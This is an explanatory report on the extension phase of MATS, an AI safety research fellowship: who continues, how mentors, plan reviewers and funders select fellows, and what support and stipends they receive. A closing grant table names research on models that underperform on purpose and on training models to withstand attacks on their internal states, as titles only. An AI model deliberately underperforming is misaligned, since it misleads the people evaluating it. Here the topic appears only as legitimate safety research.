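# Selective extension phases in AI safety research fellowships: who continues, what they get, and whether it helps

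## What is an extension phase, and why do fellowships have one?

An AI safety research fellowship is a fixed-term programme in which people who are mostly new to the field research how to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, with an experienced researcher as their mentor. Fellows get a stipend and a desk, but no degree or other formal credential. Some programmes begin with a main phase of about three months for all fellows, then fund part of the cohort to continue for several more months. This second period is called the extension phase, and fellows must apply to enter it.

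The best documented case is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a fellowship that began in late 2021 and is based mainly in Berkeley, California. MATS (2026) reports that over 500 researchers had passed through the programme by January 2026, working with more than 100 mentors. Nearly everything public about its extension comes from MATS itself, either from surveys of its fellows or from announcements meant to attract applicants, so it matters who answered each survey and how many did.

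### What happens in the main phase

Mentors are researchers at AI companies, non-profits, universities and government institutes who take on fellows alongside their own projects. A stream consists of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Applicants apply to streams, which MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares to applying to PhD supervisors. Streams belong to broad tracks such as Empirical, Theory, Policy & Governance or Biosecurity.

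A fellow can expect at least one hour a week with the mentor, plus messages in between, but arrangements vary widely by stream. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that studies neural networks mathematically, where two or three hours a week with a mentor is not unusual and fellows work in the centre's office. One biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week and tells applicants not to expect help with debugging code. In the stream that mentors at the AI company Anthropic run together, the mentors pitch projects at the start, fellows have about a week to try some out, and projects are assigned in the second week.

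Mentors can't cover everything in an hour or two a week, so research managers cover some of the rest. These MATS staff meet most fellows weekly to discuss plans, obstacles and deadlines, and also keep in touch with the mentors. A second argument for having research managers is that fellows have a reason to hide problems from mentors, who judge whether they should progress. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) made this point in MATS's retrospective on its summer 2023 cohort, in defense of the coaching service that preceded research management. That service's staff were kept separate from anyone who evaluated fellows.

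Midway through the programme, fellows must hand in a research plan that describes a way AI could cause harm, explains how the research would help, and gives a schedule for doing it. At the end, they must present at a symposium, formerly with a ten-minute talk and more recently with a poster.

After 10 to 12 weeks, a fellow has a research plan, a talk, some experiments and a mentor who might vouch for them. For the 63 fellows of Winter 2023-24, MATS reported a median score of 76 out of 100 for research plans and 86 for presentations, and the median fellow had made five new professional connections. Mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could get a first-author paper into a top conference within a year. That figure is a forecast of what the fellows could do, made by mentors who had worked with them over the winter.

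### Why the main phase is not enough

On leaving, fellows named their publication record more often than any other obstacle to a career in AI safety. According to MATS, over 60% still named it at the end of that winter's main phase. The share was higher in the summer 2023 cohort, at 75%, and Rocket and colleagues found that more of that cohort's fellows named this obstacle at the end than at the beginning. They suggested that fellows may simply have learned how much publications count.

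Fellowships have extension phases largely because the main phase leaves little time to carry out a project. A fellow who spends the first weeks choosing a project and hands in a plan halfway through a ten-week programme has about five weeks left before the symposium. In summer 2023, when the main phase lasted eight weeks, fellows had about four. Few people new to a field can run experiments, find out what went wrong, run them again and write a paper in that time.

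Fellows gave much the same account. In its retrospective on the April to July 2024 extension, MATS reported that almost all of them continued because they wanted to pursue their research further. After ten weeks they had "just started to build momentum" and were far from results strong enough to publish. They described the main phase as a time for absorbing ideas and getting oriented, and the extension as a time for finishing experiments and writing up, with fewer events to attend. Conference deadlines helped set the pace of the work. The deadline for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, fell on 22 May, about seven weeks after the extension began, and a workshop deadline followed a week later.

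This is decent evidence about motives, though the sample is small. It comes from a survey with 16 responses, mostly from fellows in London, and from later surveys and interviews with 18, out of 36 people who continued. All of them had chosen to continue. Fellows who stopped after ten weeks because their project had failed or a job was waiting would have given different answers, and 27 of the 60 fellows in summer 2023 never applied to extend.

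The complaint about momentum could also be an argument for a longer main phase for everyone. MATS lengthened its main phase from eight weeks in summer 2023 to ten and then twelve, before returning to ten for Autumn 2026. But mentor time is scarce, and a longer main phase would use more of it on every fellow, including those who don't want to continue. Rocket and colleagues also expected that some fellows in the main phase would never do research valuable enough to justify the mentoring, and they wanted stricter filtering, at the application stage or at later checkpoints. A short main phase followed by a selective extension lets a programme see some of a fellow's work before making a larger commitment. It also means that, even before the extension starts, the fellows who continue differ from those who stop.

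More practically, the extension also gives fellows somewhere to work while they look for their next role. In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues argued that many strong fellows struggle to find a position after MATS because there are few openings, and that researchers working alone get less done. They had an interest in this argument because they were making the case for their own shared office. But the winter fellows' answers are consistent with it, since funding was a bigger obstacle for them at the end of the main phase than at the start.

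### From four months in London to as much as a year in several places

MATS gives each main phase a whole number, such as 5.0, and the extension that follows it the same number with .1 in place of .0. Cohort 5.0 is the fifth main phase, in Winter 2023-24, and 5.1 is its extension. Summer 2026 was 10.0 and autumn 2026 is 11.0. These last two labels appear in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), a page of the MATS selection analysis, an unsigned website that reports aggregate statistics from MATS's application, evaluation and alumni records.

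The extension after summer 2023 ran from 18 September to 1 January. Rocket and colleagues counted 25 fellows, while MATS later reported 26 in its retrospective. The next extension, 5.1, had 36 fellows. For 2025, MATS at first kept to the same pattern, with a default of four months in London. It then lengthened the extension to 6–12 months in its call for the summer 2025 cohort (MATS, 2025). After that summer, MATS reported that 75 of 98 fellows were continuing for six months.

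| Main phase | Length | Extension | Length | Place | Fellows continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, Summer 2023 | 8 weeks | 4.1, 18 Sep 2023 to 1 Jan 2024 | about 4 months | 16 in London, 2 in Berkeley, 7 remote | 25 or 26 of 60 |
| 5.0, Winter 2023-24 | 10 weeks | 5.1, 1 Apr to 25 Jul 2024 | 4 months | 45% London, 11% Berkeley, 45% remote | 36 of 63 |
| 7.0, Winter 2024-25 | 10 weeks | 7.1, 14 Apr to 2 Aug 2025 (planned) | 4 months | London by default | – |
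| 8.0, Summer 2025 | 10 weeks | 8.1, from autumn 2025 | 6 months (6 to 12 in the call) | London by default | 75 of 98 |
| 11.0, Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | 11.1, from December 2026 | 6 to 12 months | MATS offices or other approved places | not yet known |

The share of the cohort that continued (last column) rose from roughly 42% in 2023 to 57% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. Stopping after the main phase is now the exception, and MATS tells applicants to expect that about three quarters will continue.

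The extension took place in London, even though the main phase was in Berkeley and everybody had to move. This was partly because of an office, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which opened in September 2023, the month the 4.1 extension began. LISA housed the extension alongside organisations such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Its founding team included Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who also run MATS. Fox and colleagues praised London for having offices of all the major AI companies and a pool of talented people who could not or would not move to California.

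Immigration rules were probably a bigger reason for holding the extension in London. About half of MATS fellows come from outside the United States. The call for applications to the Winter 2024-25 cohort (MATS, 2024) told foreign applicants that they could stay in the US for up to 90 days under the visa waiver scheme or up to 180 days on a B-1 visa. That cohort's main phase began on 6 January 2025, and MATS planned the extension for 14 April to 2 August. A fellow who arrived on the first day under the waiver would have had to leave around 6 April, a week before the extension began. A B-1 stay of the maximum length would have ended in early July, four weeks before the extension did. Britain allowed up to six months of independent research, which was enough for the four-month extension. MATS gave this as a reason for choosing London, and added that some fellows had mentors in time zones closer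 to the UK's.

Even so, extensions did not always follow the default. An older, undated edition of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* encouraged fellows to extend from any of four hubs: London, Berkeley, Boston or Washington DC. In 5.1, as the table shows, as many fellows worked remotely as in London. The remote fellows mostly cited visas and personal reasons. Some of them lived in the US but preferred to work elsewhere in the country rather than at the Berkeley office.

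By 2026 MATS had stopped calling London the default. It now advises participants to extend from Berkeley, London or Washington DC, and allows remote work if the mentor agrees. This is unsurprising, because London now hosts part of the main phase, not just the extension, and its visa advantage has shrunk. A six-month stay in Britain covers only the shortest of the new extensions, and MATS now provides J-1 exchange visas for participants who come to the US but no visa support for those who join at the London office.

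### How much of a fellowship is extension

With extensions this long, "three-month fellowship" is a poor description of where the time goes. Take 100 fellows in a 12-week main phase, of whom 75 continue for 26 weeks:

- main phase: 100 × 12 = 1,200 fellow-weeks
- extension: 75 × 26 = 1,950 fellow-weeks
- extension share: 1,950 / 3,150, or about 62%

MATS puts the figure at about 60%. If a share *s* of the cohort continues for *E* weeks after a main phase of *M* weeks, the extension's share of all fellow time is *sE* / (*M* + *sE*). If all 75 fellows stayed for twelve months, the extension's share would be about 76%.

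By the same calculation, the extension's share of fellow time has grown. In summer 2023, 60 fellows took part for 8 weeks and 26 of them stayed for another 15, so the extension made up about 45% of fellow time. The share was 48% for the next cohort. It reached two thirds for the summer 2025 cohort, when the main phase lasted ten weeks and 75 of 98 fellows stayed for another six months. At the 2026 proportions, a cohort of 120, roughly the present size, would spend about 28 researcher-years in the main phase and 45 in the extension.

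These figures count calendar weeks and assume that everyone works full time and stays to the end. That assumption seems fair for 5.1, since MATS reported that all 36 fellows worked full time and none dropped out. But the figures don't account for mentoring, and mentors usually meet fellows less often once the extension starts. Most of the programme's research time now falls in the phase with less supervision per week.

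## How are the fellows who continue chosen?

At MATS, fellows decide whether to apply for the extension, mentors decide whether to endorse them, reviewers score their research, and the programme's leadership makes the final decision. Until 2025, an outside funder also had to agree to pay for each fellow's extra months.

MATS describes its rules briefly, often in a single sentence, and has changed them several times:

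| Main phase | From the mentor | Money | Review of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, Summer 2023 | endorsement | outside grant | research plan, graded by one staff member and seven alumni |
| 5.0, Winter 2023-24 | endorsement | outside grant | research plan, graded by ten alumni |
| 6.0, Summer 2024 | endorsement, which the leadership usually follows | outside grant | none named |
| 7.0, Winter 2024-25 | endorsement | outside grant | none named |
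| 8.0, Summer 2025 | endorsement | outside grant no longer named | double-blind review of the research plan |
| 10.0, Summer 2026 | endorsement | MATS arranges it | double-blind review of the main-phase milestones |
| 11.0, Autumn 2026 | evaluation | MATS arranges it | MATS review of the proposed research |

MATS's September 2024 call listed endorsements and external funding as the main criteria, but its March 2025 call listed endorsement and double-blind review.

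### Deciding to apply

Rocket and colleagues report that 33 of the 60 fellows in the summer 2023 cohort applied to continue. The following winter, 50 of 63 MATS fellows applied, and MATS accepted 36 of them (72%). For later cohorts, MATS has given an approximate acceptance rate of 80% but not the number of applicants.

That number can be estimated for Summer 2025, when MATS reported 75 of 98 fellows continuing. At an acceptance rate of 80%:

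- applicants: 75 / 0.80, or about 94
- refused: 94 − 75, or about 19
- never applied: 98 − 94, or about 4

These figures are approximate because the 80% is a rounded rate for "recent cohorts", not a count for this one. If 90% of applicants had succeeded, about 83 fellows would have applied, 8 would have been rejected and 15 would not have applied. The rate can't have been much below 77%, because that would require more applicants than the 98 fellows in the cohort. So at least four in five fellows probably applied.

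| Main phase | Fellows | Applied | Accepted, of those who applied | Not accepted | Never applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, Summer 2023 | 60 | 33 (55%) | 25 (76%) | 8 | 27 |
| 5.0, Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 50 (79%) | 36 (72%) | 14 | 13 |
| 8.0, Summer 2025 (estimate) | 98 | about 94 (96%) | 75 (80%) | about 19 | about 4 |

MATS has consistently accepted between 70% and 80% of the fellows who apply for its extension. The share of the cohort that continues has nearly doubled since 2023, mainly because more fellows apply.

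The reason more of them apply is less clear. One likely reason for the rise between the first two cohorts is that fewer winter fellows had a job waiting. MATS suggested that fewer mentors hired their fellows straight after the winter programme than after the summer one. The later rise probably has more to do with money. Under the 2024 rules, fellows interested in the extension had to apply for a grant to cover housing, living costs and office space midway through the main phase, when many had only just settled on a project. Today fellows don't need a grant, and the extension lasts longer.

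Fellows have different reasons for not applying to extend. Some have found a job, and others have a degree to finish, since almost half of the winter cohort were students. Others presumably didn't like research or had a project fail. Those who found a job may well be stronger than the average fellow who continues, and those who didn't like research or whose project failed may be weaker, but in the published totals they all count as fellows who did not extend.

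### The mentor's endorsement

Mentors see more of a fellow than any other judge does, and in 2024 their opinion nearly decided who continued. MATS told applicants that year that its executive would ask mentors for an endorsement and would "usually defer to their judgment," and that funders would probably ask the mentor too.

MATS has not said how often mentors refuse, but surveys suggest that they seldom do. In summer 2023, mentors rated their support for a fellow's research continuing at 7 out of 10 or higher for 94% of fellows, according to Rocket and colleagues, though not every mentor answered. The average rating the next winter was 8.1, but the winter scale made high scores easy to give. A 10 meant that the mentor very strongly believed the fellow should get support to continue, and a 5 meant a moderate preference for the fellow continuing. Even a 1 meant only that the mentor would be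 fine with the fellow stopping, so mentors could not use the scale to say that a fellow should stop.

Mentors also have reasons to be generous. A fellow who continues will usually keep working on the mentor's research agenda, with someone else paying and fewer meetings than before. Refusing means disappointing someone the mentor has met every week for ten weeks. But supervising a fellow still takes time, and 95% of the winter mentors surveyed by MATS said that taking on another fellow would slow their own projects.

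Mentors' standards differ as well. In a reply to comments on its winter retrospective, MATS reported ratings of "value alignment", meaning how strongly a fellow is motivated by achieving good outcomes from AI. Mentors at the large AI companies gave their fellows an average of 7.3 out of 10, and other mentors gave theirs 8.0. MATS thought the company mentors might be stricter, have less committed fellows, or both. Another commenter found the second explanation much more likely. The averages can't settle this because the two groups rated different people. The same problem affects endorsements, since an 8 from a strict mentor may indicate a stronger fellow than a 9 from a lenient one.

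More detailed figures on mentor ratings come from the MATS selection analysis (2026), an unsigned site with 31 short analyses, dated 10 May 2026 and meant to help plan selection for the autumn cohort. The figures need some care because the site shows no sign of peer review and MATS's current FAQ and 2026 programme pages don't mention it. An AI system apparently helped to produce it, since the notes describe software bugs caught "during the run" and one problem "saved to project memory", which is how AI coding tools store information between sessions. Still, the site is probably a working document based on real MATS records, because it contains statistics on four cohorts of mentor evaluations that an outsider would be unlikely to have.

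It also has mistakes. The text says in one place that the summer 2026 cohort "ran" and in another that it had just started, but the site is dated several weeks before that programme began in June. A headline finding is that application data explain at most about 25% of the variation in mentor ratings, but the figure listed beneath it for one cohort is 34%. The tables are probably more reliable than the commentary, though no one has independently checked either.

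*Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a page on the site, examines whether mentors distinguish the four qualities they rate: domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the four ratings on which fellows differ most, called the first component, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component would account for 25% of the variance if the four ratings were uncorrelated, and the first would account for all of it if every mentor gave each fellow the same standardised score on all four qualities.

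The first component accounted for 62% of the variance in cohort 6.0 (95 fellows), 60% in 7.0 (76), 66% in 8.0 (106) and 69% in 9.0 (93). All four ratings had nearly equal weight in it. If every pair of ratings had the same correlation *r*, the first component's share would be (1 + 3*r*) / 4, so these figures correspond to a typical correlation of about 0.47 to 0.59. That's high, but a mentor could still consider a fellow technically strong and poorly informed about safety. The second component accounted for another 21% to 23%. The commentary gives only 10% to 15%, which doesn't match the table.

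The commentary attributes the pattern to a halo effect, in which a rater who is impressed by one of a person's qualities also rates their other qualities more highly. This may be right, but the same pattern would appear if fellows who were good at one thing really were good at the others. To tell these explanations apart, several people would have to rate the same fellow independently. Some fellows did have more than one evaluation, but the analysis averages these and doesn't show how closely they agreed.

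When choosing fellows for the extension, MATS loses little by asking mentors for one overall endorsement instead of four scores, because four ratings from the same mentor mostly repeat one opinion. That opinion may still be wrong, and asking for four ratings wouldn't correct it.

### The research plan and its reviewers

Reviewers see the work but not the person who did it. The winter 2023-24 rubric described by MATS gave up to 20 points for the account of the harm the research would address, 40 for the explanation of how the research would help, and 40 for the planned activities and outputs. The median marks were 15, 32 and 32. The case for doing the research was therefore worth 60 of the 100 points, and none of the points directly rewarded results.

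These grades had little influence on extension decisions at first. MATS listed them among its criteria that winter but wrote that they would only "occasionally" inform the decisions. In the previous cohort, Rocket and colleagues found that some fellows neglected the plan, either because they weren't applying or because they already had funding and didn't expect the grade to matter much. Some mentors told their fellows to put research first. A low grade could therefore mean a bad plan or a good fellow with other priorities.

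Since 2025 the review has mattered more, at least officially. It became one of only two criteria that MATS named for Summer 2025, and for the following year MATS extended it from the research plan to the main-phase milestones, which normally also include a poster. "Double-blind" usually means that reviewers and authors don't know each other's identities. This protects fellows from favouritism, but anonymity may be hard to achieve in a small field. An alumnus who knows the mentors' agendas can often guess which stream a plan came from, and fellows present their posters in person at the symposium.

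Do reviewers and mentors agree about who is good? *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, another page of the selection analysis, compares the two using rank correlations. (SRP and FRP are MATS's abbreviations for the research plan in different cohorts.) A rank correlation ignores the size of the scores and compares only the order in which they place people. It is 1 if two judges put everyone in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is

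ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of people and *d* is the difference between a person's two ranks. Suppose that reviewers rank five fellows first to fifth, and mentors rank the same five third, fourth, first, second and fifth. The differences are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, their squares add up to 16, and ρ = 1 − 96/120 = 0.2. The judges agree about who is worst and disagree about everyone else.

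The first three columns below contain the real figures. The last two are calculated from them, the final one by assuming that both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

| Cohort | Fellows | Rank correlation | Rough 95% range | Pairs of fellows placed in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 72 | 0.23 | 0.00 to 0.44 | 58% |
| 8.0 | 98 | 0.11 | −0.09 to 0.30 | 54% |
| 9.0 | 86 | 0.06 | −0.15 to 0.27 | 52% |

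When two fellows are picked at random, plan scores match the mentors' ordering slightly more often than a coin toss would. The decline from 0.23 to 0.06, which the commentary emphasizes, could easily be chance with samples this small, and the rubric also changed between cohorts. It is safer to conclude that the agreement was weak in all three cohorts.

If MATS refused the 20 fellows with the lowest plan scores in a cohort of 100, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that about 6 of them were also among the 20 whom mentors rated lowest. With a correlation of 0.06, it would be 4 or 5, and random selection would give 4. In either case, most of the refused fellows would be among the 80 whom mentors rated highest.

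MATS doesn't decide on plan scores alone, so its choices probably match the mentors' views more closely than the scores do. Still, noise matters most for fellows near the cutoff, where a different reviewer or a stricter mentor could change the decision. A fellow with an excellent plan and an enthusiastic mentor will get in whoever the reviewers are. If mentors endorse nearly everyone, the plan review decides many of the close cases.

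There are several innocent explanations for such weak agreement, and they can all be true at once:

- **Different qualities.** A fellow can argue well for a line of research and be slow at running experiments. The commentary itself suggests that the 9.0 rubric captured something other than what mentors value.
- **Unreliable scores.** Error in either measure pulls the correlation towards zero. If half the variation in each set of scores were error, a correlation of 0.23 would correspond to a true one of about 0.46.
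- **Mentors' differing standards.** The analysis pools ratings from many mentors, so a strict mentor's best fellow can rank below a lenient mentor's average one.
- **A narrow range.** Everyone in the comparison has already survived a competitive application process. When the weakest candidates are missing, any two measures of quality will tend to agree less.

The last point is probably also relevant to a coding test used in admissions. According to the selection analysis, in three cohorts the test predicted who got into the main phase but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings.

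There is little independent evidence that plan scores capture anything important, and they don't predict later publications either. MATS would be right to use both plan reviews and mentor ratings if they captured different qualities that both mattered, and a high correlation between them would only have shown that one was redundant. The selection analysis recommends keeping the plan as a useful exercise for fellows and relying on mentor evaluations to judge how well someone did. MATS has kept a review of the proposed research in its criteria for autumn 2026.

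### The funder as a second selector

Before 2025, fellows needed outside funding to continue, even if their mentor and reviewers approved. The money usually came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that gives grants to individuals and small projects, or from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. MATS also treated a grant as an outside opinion on the research.

In winter 2023-24 this opinion seems to have been decisive. MATS reported that 42 fellows applied to the LTFF for the extension and 30 of them got grants. Another 5 had arrived with funding they could use, so 35 fellows had funding, and MATS accepted 36. The two groups may not be exactly the same people, and the LTFF figures may be incomplete. MATS said the 42 applicants were 76% of the cohort, but they were 67% of its 63 fellows, so the 76% probably refers to those who answered a survey. Even so, nearly all the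 funded fellows seem to have been accepted, and few others.

The funder was less independent than it might seem. Many fellows reused parts of their research plan in the grant application, and MATS had designed the plan around the LTFF's form. An LTFF grantmaker, Thomas Larsen, gave the fellows a workshop on how the fund made its decisions. If the funder asked the mentor for an endorsement, as MATS expected, the mentor's opinion influenced the decision both directly and through the funder. Two of the three criteria in 2024 overlapped heavily with the third. But the funder was the only judge outside the programme, and it could have spent the money on people with no connection to MATS.

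MATS now decides who continues. It tells fellows that they don't need to find funding, because it will arrange this for those it accepts. This is fairer to fellows who are good at research but bad at grant applications, and fellows no longer depend on how much money the LTFF has that season. MATS has also had to reject more applicants itself. In 2024, LTFF rejections could account for up to 12 of the 14 applicants who didn't get in. An estimated 19 didn't get in after Summer 2025, and apparently none of them were rejected by an outside funder.

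### How selective is the final decision?

MATS's executive team makes the final decision. MATS has not published a minimum score, the weight of each criterion, or what happens when a mentor endorses a fellow whose plan the reviewers disliked. It also refers to "other supplementary information" in its current FAQ without explaining what this is.

Getting into the extension is much easier than getting into MATS itself. In winter 2023-24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants for the main phase. For summer 2026, it made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants, or 5%, according to the selection analysis. Suppose applicants' quality followed a bell curve and MATS could measure it perfectly. The best 15% would then average about 1.6 standard deviations above their pool, while the best 80% would average only 0.35 above theirs. If the selection process correlated 0.5 with true quality, that 0.35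 would fall to less than 0.2.

The extension's filter can create a large gap between accepted and refused fellows while hardly changing the average of those who continue, because a filter that passes four in five mostly works by removing people from the bottom. Under perfect measurement, the refused fifth would average 1.4 standard deviations below the applicant average and 1.75 below those accepted. Measurement error shrinks this gap too, to about 0.9 at a correlation of 0.5.

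MATS's public figures for how many fellows continue don't quite agree. MATS puts acceptance at roughly 80% of fellows who apply, and said in January 2026 that about 75% of all fellows continue. Those figures are compatible if almost everyone applies. But MATS's announcement for the autumn cohort (MATS, 2026) says that over 80% of *fellows* receive an extension, which would be impossible with 80% of applicants accepted, even if every fellow applied. The announcement may reflect a newer cohort with a higher acceptance rate, or "fellows" may be a mistake for "applicants". The 75 out of 98 from Summer 2025 is the firmest recent figure because it is an actual count.

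For the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS extensions now last six months by default, and fellows can then apply for another six. MATS has given no acceptance rate for the second six months, so a "6 to 12 month" extension is best understood as six months with a chance of more.

### Fellows who do not continue

Of the 63 fellows in winter 2023-24, 27 did not go on to the extension. Thirteen never applied, and MATS did not accept the other 14. Two of those 14 applications were still pending when MATS published its winter retrospective, so it had rejected only 12 at that point. The outcomes of these 27 people aren't reported. MATS followed up five months after the extension, but only with fellows who had taken part in it, and half of them didn't respond.

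Some fellows who leave have other options. Mentors have hired fellows directly, and MATS tells applicants that fellows in the stream run by Anthropic's mentors frequently receive funding and continued mentorship after MATS to finish their project. MATS doesn't specify whether this support comes through the extension, but a fellow who can get both elsewhere has less need to apply for an extension.

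The consequences of a refusal have also changed. Under the old rules, a fellow with an LTFF grant but no place in the extension might still have been able to do the research alone, with the fund's consent. A fellow whom the LTFF turned down had neither money nor a place. Today a fellow refused by MATS loses the stipend, housing and computing budget in one decision. They can still apply to an outside funder, but they have little time, especially if they hear late, because the extension usually begins about two weeks after the main phase ends.

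The best account of people who leave partway concerns a much harsher filter that comes before the extension decision. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of neural networks, runs a training phase before MATS's main phase. In winter 2023-24 he admitted 30 people to it, and 10 progressed, chosen mainly on a two-week research project done in pairs. Rocket and colleagues noted that in the previous cohort, mentors with such a filter told trainees their chances in advance. One trainee who didn't get through wrote that the experience had helped him decide whether to continue in that field. MATS chose the testimonial, so it is not evidence about the typical case, and losing a place after a month of training is different from losing one after ten weeks of work on a project.

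The group of fellows who did not extend has also changed over time. After summer 2023, 27 of the 35 had never applied. The following winter, the group was split almost evenly between fellows who had never applied and fellows who had been rejected. After summer 2025, around 19 of the 23 had applied and been rejected, if the acceptance rate was about 80%. Comparisons between extended and non-extended fellows therefore mostly involve people who chose to leave for the summer 2023 cohort, and people MATS turned down for the summer 2025 cohort.

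## What do extended fellows receive, and what does it cost?

Fellows who enter the extension keep their mentor, work with a research manager and can use a shared office. They also get enough money to do research full time. But they lose most of the scheduled activities and a good part of the mentor's attention.

### Less of the mentor, more of the research manager

MATS reported that mentors usually gave less frequent support during the 2024 extension than in the main phase. Fellows who went through the extension advised their successors to expect mentors to engage "much less frequently", to agree on the amount of support beforehand, and to have a plan in case the mentor was absent.

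Research managers filled some of the gap. Their role was experimental in the 2023 extension, but for 2024 MATS made it a regular service, offered it to every fellow, and increased the London team to two full-time staff. The managers met fellows weekly, worked more closely with mentors than before, and helped with papers as conference deadlines approached. The two in London had 8 fellows each if they covered only the 16 based there, or 18 each if they covered the whole cohort of 36.

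Fellows found their managers' help more useful in the extension than in the main phase. MATS thought this was largely because mentors were less involved and fellows had to be more independent. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the managers got better at their job, since the same weekly meeting is more useful to someone who has few others. MATS gave no scores for either phase, and the end-of-extension survey mostly reached fellows in London, who shared an office with the managers.

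Fellows mentioned emotional support, accountability, project planning and advice on dealing with their mentors. Some were independent enough to need little of this. Others, especially junior fellows who had never had a manager, weren't sure what to ask for. Some wanted managers to be more proactive so that nobody would "fall through the cracks".

A research manager can't fully replace a mentor who knows the subject. Fellows solved many technical problems by trial and error, which most considered normal, but some wanted more help with storing experimental results, managing software within a team, or training language models with reinforcement learning. In one case, new fellows were extending the research of a previous fellow they didn't know. MATS estimated an early introduction could have saved them several weeks. It thought research managers could introduce their own fellows to each other,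 but would need mentors' help to make such connections across a whole cohort.

### Fewer events and more time alone

The main phase has workshops, talks and office hours, but the 2024 extension had almost no compulsory structure, and fellows could start late. In London, MATS ran short talks on Tuesdays, and organisations such as Apollo Research gave talks at the office on Thursdays. The cohort also visited Google DeepMind, where fellows could pitch their projects to safety researchers. Fellows in Berkeley could attend events at FAR Labs, the shared office where they worked.

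Many fellows liked having fewer commitments. One, Sara Price, told MATS that the extension was "actually the most valuable part", because she had more time to explore and could work with people from other streams. Others felt isolated, missed the energy of the main phase, or struggled with motivation and productivity. Having fewer commitments suits fellows with a clear project and collaborators better than those with neither.

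Several fellows suggested light remedies, such as soft deadlines and optional group discussions. MATS was considering similar changes, including formal opening and closing events and regular meetings for the cohort to share progress. Former fellows recommended finding collaborators early and approaching people at the office, even if it meant "awkwardly walking up to them".

### Offices, visas and remote fellows

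Of the 36 fellows in the 2024 extension, about 16 worked from LISA in London, 4 from FAR Labs and 16 remotely. MATS reported that 58% of the fellows who signed up for the London office came regularly, 25% less often, and 17% rarely or never. These percentages don't fit 16 people, but they match 7, 3 and 2 people out of 12, so they probably come from 12 survey answers.

Each London fellow used to get a separate invoice for using LISA. This made some sense when fellows had their own grants, but MATS acknowledged that it created extra administrative work for everyone. MATS itself now coordinates office space for the extension.

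Remote fellows got less than those in London. They had research management, but MATS didn't usually pay for an office elsewhere. Some got access to shared offices such as FAR Labs or Constellation. They also missed the talks and chance conversations in London. MATS was considering better support for remote fellows, and fellows asked for research managers to help remote colleagues meet people. Few remote fellows seem to have answered the end-of-extension survey, so it may understate how isolating the extension was for them.

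Fellows can now choose between Berkeley, London, Washington DC and remote work, but visas can still restrict the choice. Britain's six-month limit allows a six-month extension in London if the fellow spent the main phase elsewhere. But some fellows now spend the main phase in London too, and twelve weeks there, a two-week break and a 26-week extension add up to 40 weeks, well over the limit.

MATS doesn't let fellows on J-1 visas do the main phase part-time in the US, though they can do so remotely or from Britain. MATS doesn't state in its FAQ whether the J-1 arrangement also covers the extension, so a foreign applicant who hopes to stay in Berkeley for nine months or more may want to ask before accepting.

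### The present offer

MATS says it arranges funding for a monthly stipend, housing and compute (the computing power fellows need to train or test AI models) during the extension. It also coordinates office space and support staff. MATS promises travel and weekday lunches and dinners for the main phase, but doesn't mention them for the extension. Fellows receive their main-phase money as a grant for independent research, not as wages, and may owe tax on it depending on where they live.

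The Winter 2027 main phase ends on 10 April, so the extension would begin in late April, after the usual two-week break. MATS's FAQ gives a December start date, which is probably left over from the autumn timetable.

MATS calls the extension "fully funded" but publishes no amounts for it. The closest guide is what it pays in the main phase, where both the stipend and the compute budget have recently gone up:

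| Main phase | Length | Stipend | Compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | up to $16,000 a month in technical tracks, up to $8,000 in others |

The figures come from the calls for applications that MATS published for the three cohorts. The winter stipend is $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for twelve weeks, so a "month" here means four weeks.

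Suppose that MATS paid the same rates in a six-month extension. This is an assumption, since the actual rates could be higher or lower. A fellow would then receive:

- stipend: 26 weeks × $1,600 = $41,600
- compute in a technical track: 6.5 four-week months × $16,000 = up to $104,000
- compute in a non-technical track: 6.5 four-week months × $8,000 = up to $52,000

The compute figures are maximums, and many fellows would spend far less. A policy researcher may need little more than subscriptions to a few AI models. But a technical fellow who used the full budget would cost more in compute than in stipend. Housing, office space, research managers and other MATS staff are additional costs, which MATS doesn't publish per extended fellow. Stipends alone would cost $3.7 million for 90 extended fellows, or three quarters of a cohort of 120.

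AI companies donate some of the compute. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists credits and subscriptions worth about $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024. These donations are small compared with the fellows' compute budgets, which totaled $1.44 million in summer 2026 ($12,000 for each of 120 fellows).

### What earlier fellows lived on

Actual amounts exist for some fellows who extended before 2025, when they had to find their own funding. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues listed grants in the Long-Term Future Fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024. Seven of the grants explicitly paid for a MATS extension, one of them in 2023 and the others in 2024:

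| Research | Grant | Months | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting concepts from inside models (2023) | $27,892 | 3 | $9,297 |
| Training models to withstand attacks on their internal states | $23,159 | 4 | $5,790 |
| Whether language models recognise their own writing | $34,100 | 4 | $8,525 |
| How values develop during training | $17,500 | 3 | $5,833 |
| Personas, and models that underperform on purpose | $30,458 | 4 | $7,615 |
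| Preventing misuse and removing dangerous knowledge | $15,075 | 4 | $3,769 |
| The inner workings of Mamba, a type of language model | $60,000 | 6 | $10,000 |

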